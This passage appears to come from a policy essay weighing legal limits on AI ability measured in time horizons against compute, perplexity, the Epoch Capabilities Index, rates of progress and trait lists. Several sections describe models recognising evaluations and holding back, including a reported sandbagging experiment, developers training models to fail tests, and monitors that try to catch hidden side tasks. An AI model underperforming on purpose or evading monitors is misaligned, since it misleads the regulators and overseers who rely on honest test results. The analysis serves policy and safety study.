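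Tests during training replace some of the guesswork with measurements. Developers regularly save copies of a model, known as checkpoints, as it learns, and a tester could run each one through the suite. Early checkpoints would reveal little, because a model that has only learned to predict text does badly as an agent. Much of the skill the suite measures comes from reinforcement learning near the end of training, when the horizon may rise quickly.

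Suppose a model's horizon doubles every month near the end of training, from 12 hours to 48 in the last two months. If a test takes two weeks and training continues in the meantime, a model whose checkpoint measures 18 hours will have reached about 25 hours by the time the result arrives. The developer would have to either pause training during each test, which is expensive when thousands of chips stand idle, or end training well below the limit. Testers could save time by running a few long tasks on every checkpoint and the full suite only when those results came close to the limit.

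A developer may still cross the limit by accident, and the model clause would give it a strong reason to hide the result. A better law would protect developers who stop at once, report what they have built, and keep the model secure and out of use. Prosecutors could then focus on developers who continue.

### How a model can look weaker than it is

A developer can train a model on tasks much like those in the test, so that it learns the format and common tricks without getting much better at anything else. The test tasks may also leak into the training data. Under a ceiling, this kind of training would hurt the developer by making the model look more dangerous than it is. Developers would still do it, because the same practice tasks help make a product that customers want.

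Test tasks can leak into training data by accident. Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 34 have published instructions and solutions, with a request not to train on them. These tasks include all five of the long research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench. METR found that leaving out the published tasks changed the 50% horizon by 5 to 10 percent for most models, but lowered it by 40 percent for Opus 4.6, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

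Nearly all of that drop came from the RE-Bench tasks. One of them involves improving a small chat model by reinforcement learning. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded at it, but Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any published task, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at making programs faster or better, which is what RE-Bench tests. METR therefore suspects that the scores are genuine and that a few tasks have too much influence. With a ten-hour limit, a court would have had to decide whether those tasks counted.

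A developer that knew the tasks could stay under a ceiling by training its model to fail them while keeping its other abilities. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognized the official emissions test and cut pollution while the test ran. American regulators exposed the fraud in 2015, after researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but an AI model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a great deal about how people test AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models before release, published evidence of this on December 2, 2026. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment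 evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, not how much it can do.

A model can recognize a test without acting on that knowledge. Anthropic tried to measure the effect of this awareness by examining its models' internal workings during its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an AI judge connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

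Those audits concern behavior, and a model that recognizes a capability test could still do its best. But in 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, showed that some models hold back when a high score has unwelcome consequences. It gave models multiplication problems and a document saying that a score above 50 percent would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34 percent right, compared with 99 percent when it had a reason to do well. A legal ceiling would put every model near the limit in a similar position, and newspapers and court records would describe the consequences in detail.

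### Countermeasures and their limits

Keeping the tasks secret and replacing them often makes it harder to train a model on the test, but secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding faulty tasks. A defendant would reasonably ask to see the tasks used to judge its model illegal. Judges could restrict access to lawyers and independent experts, as they do with trade secrets, but a suite used in several court cases would not stay secret for long.

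Testers can also watch for deliberate failure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that capable models may hold back in evaluations, and that METR has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance. A monitor is usually another AI model that reads what the agent does and, where possible, its written reasoning. METR tested the idea by giving agents a hidden side task alongside an ordinary one and asking a second model to spot the side task. The monitor's success rate depended on the relative strength of the two models. A regulator might therefore need a monitor nearly as capable as the model under suspicion, which perhaps only the developer or a competitor could supply.

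This defense may also be getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the UK AISI's article, tracked the properties that make it possible to monitor models and found that many were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

METR is exploring two other methods, mainly for tests of how models behave. One is to build simulations so realistic that a model can't tell them from ordinary use, although METR is unsure whether this is feasible. It might be easier for capability tests, because a long programming task looks much like a customer's request. The other is to use probes, small programs that check a model's internal activity for signs that it is thinking about being tested. Probes need access to the inside of the model, so a regulator would have to demand that access by law. They would also show only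 that the model suspected a test, not how much longer its horizon would otherwise have been.

Volkswagen was caught by comparing laboratory results with real-world performance, and the same method would work for AI. If a model fails most 20-hour tasks in the laboratory but regularly completes similar jobs for customers, somebody should investigate. This check is possible only once the model is in use, and if the model is never released outside the company, the developer would again hold the evidence.

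A statute could at least make the developer responsible for an accurate result, whoever or whatever caused the error. If prosecutors had to prove that somebody had taught the model to fail, they would lose whenever the model had learned to do so on its own.

### A test in the statute or in the hands of an agency

Parliament could write the test into the law or let an agency maintain it. American fuel economy rules take the first approach. In 1975, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to measure passenger cars by the procedures it was using that year, or by others that gave comparable results. Manufacturers still have to meet the national standards on that basis. The agency was free to make the figures on window stickers more realistic, and since the 2008 models these have reflected faster driving, air conditioning and cold weather. The same car therefore has two official mileage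 figures, and the one on the sticker is roughly a fifth lower.

The frozen test lets manufacturers plan years ahead, prevents anyone from tightening the standard by quietly changing the procedure, and keeps results from different decades comparable. It has lasted because cars change slowly. The average mileage of new American vehicles took nearly 50 years to double, while time horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 months. If Congress had frozen TH1.1 in January 2026, the test could not have supported a 24-hour limit even on the day the law passed.

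The MMLU threshold in the campaigners' proposal is similarly outdated. It would forbid training a model that scores as well as GPT-4 did in March 2023 (86.4 percent), although far more capable models are now in everyday use.

Encryption products in the United States follow the other design. Federal law requires government agencies to follow security standards but leaves the technical content to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST issued versions of its standard for encryption products, FIPS 140, in 1994, 2001 and 2019. Accredited private laboratories test each product, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart issue the certificates. An AI regulator could similarly have organizations such as METR run the tests while the government controls the standard and decides whether a system meets it.

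NIST also had to decide what would happen to products that had passed the old test. It began accepting tests under the 2019 version in September 2020 and let the earlier certificates remain valid until September 2026. Six years gives manufacturers of encryption chips ample time to adapt. At the recent pace, AI time horizons would double 20 times in that period, a millionfold increase, so an AI agency would have to change test suites within months.

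Hours on one suite don't convert neatly into hours on the next, but the ranking of models is more stable, so an agency could use that to set the new limit. It would test the same models on both suites and place the limit between the strongest model that was legal and the weakest that was not. Those models would all keep their legal status, even if the number of hours in the limit changed.

An agency with this much freedom could also abuse it by choosing easier long tasks to ban a product, and a minister friendly to the industry could order it to choose harder ones. Parliament should therefore keep the political choices, such as the success rate, whose working hours count and who bears the uncertainty. The agency could manage the task suite, the scaffolds, the token budget and the curve, as long as it published its methods and gave developers a right of appeal.

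A clause on those lines would be longer than the one above:

> No person may operate or continue to train an AI system once the Authority has found that its 50% time horizon exceeds 24 hours on the task suite then in force. A developer must submit a system for testing as soon as the developer or the Authority expects its horizon to exceed 10 hours.

The second figure leaves room for a jump of 2.4 times, like the one from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. But the redraft no longer forbids building a system above the limit. If a developer's current model had a time horizon of 9 hours and its next one reached 30, the company would have a system above the limit and could lawfully use it until the Authority finished its test.

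## How does a limit in hours compare with the other proposed yardsticks?

A limit in hours can't stop a company from building a forbidden model, because testers can't measure a model's time horizon until it exists. The main alternatives are training compute, perplexity, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate of progress and lists of dangerous traits. Some of these avoid this problem but have others.

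### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is that the main stage of training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The developer chooses both figures before training starts, so a regulator can refuse permission in advance.

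*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty that limits the computation used in training. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Inspectors could enforce these limits because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

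The limit is low enough that nobody could legally train another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

A fixed limit on operations weakens over time because developers keep getting more ability out of each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that pace, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in about two years and seven months, and would then be legal under the treaty. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, but inspectors can count chips in a warehouse far more easily than they can check what a researcher is working on.

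In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10<sup>26</sup> a starting point for regulation when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup>, although McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

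backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took the news as a serious blow to treaties that rely on tracking chips, because the less compute a dangerous model takes, the more unmonitored computers could train one. Another LessWrong user replied that "most" models leaves room for Anthropic's strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The reply is fair. Anthropic's statement shows that a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> would miss capable models, but not that the most capable ones are cheap to train.

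A time horizon measures what a model can do, regardless of what it cost to train, so it would reflect these gains in efficiency, but only after the developer had paid for and built the model.

### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability to each token that could come next in a text. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how much the actual next token surprises the model, on average:

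$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* to the power of *L*. A log-perplexity of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Testers measure the model after pretraining, which teaches it to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

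In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of 13 models and proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Manheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length.

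Pachocki's main argument is that surprising new abilities come mostly from better compression, which perplexity measures. Measuring perplexity also requires no human baseliners or week-long tasks. Unlike compute, perplexity reflects better algorithms, as long as they improve pretraining. Kaplan (2026) agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity is an excellent research tool and can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

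But oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes three drawbacks that Kaplan sees in using it as a limit. It doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test, and a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The figures below illustrate the first drawback. AECI is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

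| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores well below o3 and o1. METR's horizons differ even more. On the original task suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-4o about nine, although their log-perplexities are almost identical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit would have hardly registered AI agents' progress over that period from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of several hours.

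In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.70 would take eight years at the old pace and less than 14 months at the new one. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's capability index, MCI, shows a change in trend at that time.

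Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that three METR researchers suggested an explanation on December 5 for the gap between the perplexity of OpenAI's models and their scores on capability measures. Besides differing in how well they predict text, models differ in how well they use output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. A model that gets better at long reasoning can score higher on benchmarks without predicting text any better. OpenAI's models have relied on these two strengths to different degrees over time, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports. If it is right, a perplexity limit would restrict only one of the two sources of ability.

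The sudden drop may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast pace may not last, and it would be a poor basis for predicting when models will reach 0.70.

#### Units and loopholes

Companies split text into tokens differently, and Manheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total surprise of 1,170. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their models have log-perplexities of 0.90 and 0.65, and the second model is already past Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference, and OpenAI employees replied that this adjustment is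 easy. The companies also measure their models on different text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a neutral party could make a shared test set fairly easily.

Their essay for the AI Futures Project treats gaming as a more serious problem. If a model gave the letter Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, however capable the model was. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. They might also disagree about what counts as a trick, for instance if a company started training its models to predict several tokens at once.

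Larsen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing AI down. They also worry that today's pretrained models may already be strong enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. And companies could keep discovering better algorithms without using them, then advance very quickly if somebody lifted or broke the limit. This last problem would be slightly worse under a limit in hours, because companies would have to store up all their progress, whereas a perplexity limit would let them use their progress in reinforcement learning.

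Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 points for the best such models overall. A limit could therefore, at most, slow progress to about half its speed, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies, especially if a limit forced them to put all their effort into later training.

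### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models that took different tests on a single scale, much as exam boards compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer estimates all three together from a large table of results. The equation has the same form as METR's success curve, but its difficulty value comes from AI models' scores, so nobody has to time people on tasks.

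A benchmark's steepness, meaning how quickly scores rise as models become more capable, matters as much as its difficulty. Epoch AI measures both models and benchmarks on a scale that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more points on the scale to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

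The main advantage of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) over time horizons is its breadth. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* prefers it as a measure of general ability because it uses much more data from more varied tests. METR's time-horizon chart mainly shows how consistently models succeed at longer coding tasks.

Analysts also use the ECI to estimate time horizons for models that METR hasn't tested. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. A model's horizon would then be

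$$h = h_0 \times 2^{(C - C_0)/5}$$

where *h*<sub>0</sub> and *C*<sub>0</sub> are the horizon and the ECI of a model that METR has tested. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's ECI of 154, in the data of Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, is four points above GPT-5's, which implies a horizon 1.7 times as long as GPT-5's. Starting from GPT-5's 2.3 hours on the original suite, that gives about four hours. The ECI's own interval for the model, from 151.5 to 158.4, gives a range of about three to seven hours, without counting any error in the conversion.

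The conversion seems to work better for the trend than for individual models. Ivanov cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best ECI score rises by 16.6 points a year. At five points per doubling, horizons double every 3.6 months, which matches METR's latest figure. But Naam's converted 80% horizon for the best models of September was about three times as long as METR's November results suggest. The two measures may also agree on the trend partly because they share flaws. Lewis warns that both may have sped up in 2024 because of a common measurement artifact, so they may not independently confirm the same change.

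At the same conversion rate, Ivanov's 6.9 points a year would let time horizons double about every nine months under a perplexity freeze, only a little slower than the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper.

An ECI score has two serious problems as a legal limit. A figure of 160 means nothing by itself, so a parliament could only explain it by naming models above and below it. A model's score can also change when the model hasn't, because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results arrive and may change the two models that anchor the scale. A statute could freeze one version of the index, but then it would depend on benchmarks that eventually saturate.

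The index may also miss specialists. A model that is extraordinarily good at breaking into computers but little else could have a low ECI, and so stay below a single limit on overall ability despite being dangerous. Epoch AI does publish a separate index for cybersecurity, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits ability into four skills, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI.

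### The rate of progress

A law could also limit how fast AI improves. Anthropic's voluntary policy already has such a threshold, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes. The threshold is met if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

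This approach addresses the danger that AI will improve itself faster than people can supervise. It could warn people even if nobody knew which level of ability was dangerous. But people could dispute how to measure the speed of improvement, which earlier period to compare it with, and what caused it.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard this is. In its public risk report in August, the company stated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a true figure that could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the same private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July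 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

METR then published its own assessment on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic and held around fifteen interviews. They estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

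Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the continued acceleration to AI. METR says that even the researchers who saw the redacted evidence found several plausible interpretations for much of it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. A company can make a voluntary commitment on that basis, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove what a company expected.

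In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI began progressing roughly twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic did the same about a year later. Anthropic may have adopted the technique later, in which case AI researchers need not be the cause. A legal threshold based on each company's own past would then penalize companies for catching up.

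Cotra reads the evidence very differently. Growth in computing power also contributes to progress, so a company would have to find better algorithms two to three times as fast to double the overall pace through algorithms alone. Finding them takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, she reasons, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. The necessary speed-up grows to perhaps tenfold as the easier discoveries run out, and Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

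Cotra's estimate, though very uncertain, is close to the tenfold speed-up that METR named as a danger in November 2025. METR judged then that a 20-hour horizon was too short to produce such a speed-up. The best public models passed 20 hours around August 2026. If Cotra is right, researchers reached roughly that speed-up soon afterward, which would support using time horizons as a warning. However, Anthropic's staff use internal models, which may have longer horizons than the public ones.

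Unlike a limit on ability, a limit on speed would also let a company improve its models at the old pace forever without breaking the law. If its best model had a 40-hour horizon that doubled every seven months, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in little more than three years.

A rule about the speed of AI progress could use time horizons to measure it. The doubling time has fallen from about 207 days to 110, so horizons are now growing about 1.9 times as fast. ErnestScribbler showed that errors in the human completion times affect the doubling time far less than they affect individual horizons, so such a rule could use the more reliable part of METR's data. Applying it would still require results from several successive models, and by then the best of them would be well ahead of where the acceleration began.

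### Lists of traits

The bill by Sanders and Casar bans both superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, so that the law can apply before anyone has built a superintelligence. Hernández's examples suggest that these traits might include self-copying without help, gathering resources at scale and deceiving people systematically.

Traits identify the danger more directly than any number, and a list of them can cover cases that a limit in hours misses. It can include help with making a biological weapon, even if the AI needs only five minutes to give it, or the ability of many agents to coordinate an attack. It can also cover dangers that don't depend on general ability.

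But naming a capability does not define a test for it. Copying itself without help could mean that an AI copies a file, which is easy for any agent with access to it, or that it rents computers, earns money to pay for them and evades the police for a year, which is extremely hard. Anthropic ran into this problem with its early trigger for self-replication, which it later dropped. Deception is even harder to test for, because testers would have to distinguish systematic deception from occasional lies and honest mistakes.

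A statute can make a trait more precise by setting a threshold for it. For example, it could forbid an AI that keeps itself running for 30 days without human help in a realistic simulation. This is close to a time horizon, but the task is chosen for its danger instead of drawn from ordinary software work. Testers could judge the result without knowing how long a human would take. However, they would need a separate test for every trait, and each would be vulnerable to deliberate failure, as METR's tests are.

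### The six yardsticks compared

The ratings below are rough judgments on the five tests for a legal yardstick. They assume that a regulator has legal access to the models and the developers' records.

| Yardstick | Measured in time to act? | Same answer from different testers? | Keeps its meaning? | Hard to game? | Tracks the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Good: known before training | Good: operations can be counted | Poor: each operation buys more ability every year | Fair: chips are hard to hide, but better algorithms avoid the limit | Poor: measures an input |
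| Perplexity | Fair: available after pretraining, before reinforcement learning | Fair: needs shared text and common units | Poor: later training adds ability at the same score | Poor: small changes can raise the score | Fair: reflects general ability, but only from pretraining |
| ECI | Fair: needs a working model, but mostly short tests | Fair: one formula, but the benchmarks are a choice | Fair: the scale continues, but old scores shift | Fair: a model must fail many tests convincingly | Fair: broad, but can miss specialists |
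| Rate of progress | Poor: visible only after several models | Poor: methods gave 1.1 to 2.9 for one company | Fair: depends on the period chosen for comparison | Poor: the developer holds the evidence | Fair: catches runaway research, but not steady growth |
| List of traits | Fair: needs a working model | Poor: few agreed tests or cutoffs | Fair: the words last, but their interpretation may change | Poor: a model can hide a trait | Good: names the danger directly |
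| Time horizon | Fair: one to two weeks, on a working model | Poor: depends on tasks, human times and curve | Fair: hours stay familiar, but task suites change | Poor: a model can fail on purpose | Fair: suits long solo projects, but misses short expert tasks |

Time horizons don't get a "good" rating on any of the five tests, but a statute that specified the task suite and the method would improve their rating on the second. Voters can also understand an hour of work far more easily than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a log-perplexity of 0.70 or an ECI of 160, which is an advantage the tests don't cover.

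### Using several yardsticks together

A time horizon measures ability much better than compute does, but it is available later. A law could therefore use compute to decide which models need a test, and the horizon to decide which of them are illegal.

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If registration were required at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the figure Anthropic recommends, the developer would have to register the run before starting. The regulator could prepare its tasks and agree on access during pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. It could measure perplexity at the end of that stage to help forecast the model's strength and decide how often to test during reinforcement learning, but only the horizon tests would decide whether training had to stop.

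This would reduce the regulator's work, because most small models would never reach the trigger. It would also fix the worst fault of a compute limit, that of banning harmless models along with dangerous ones. A model that used a lot of compute but had a short horizon would stay legal.

The ECI could help a regulator catch models that fail the official tests on purpose. If a model's ECI implied a horizon of 60 hours but it managed only 15 on the official suite, the regulator would have reason to investigate. The gap alone wouldn't prove deliberate failure, because converting ECI scores to hours introduces errors. But a developer would struggle to hide the gap, because it would have to make its model fail dozens of unrelated benchmarks in a consistent way, and independent testers produce many of those results.

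Anthropic also favors using several measures. oaoage reports that the company wants to track AI's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. None of these measures would make a clear criminal limit, but a regulator could use them to decide when a test or a safety margin needs updating.

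How a statute combines the measures matters as much as which ones it chooses. If a model were illegal only when it exceeded every limit, a developer could avoid the ban by gaming the weakest measure. But banning any model that exceeds a single limit could outlaw a harmless product whenever one measure gave a false alarm. A sensible compromise is to let any one measure trigger a test, since an unnecessary test takes only a few weeks, and to base the ban on the test's result.

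The compute trigger would still need regular cuts. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the trigger would have to fall tenfold about every 15 months to cover models of the same ability. It would drop from 10<sup>25</sup> operations today to MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in early 2028. As it fell, more universities and small companies would have to register their training runs.
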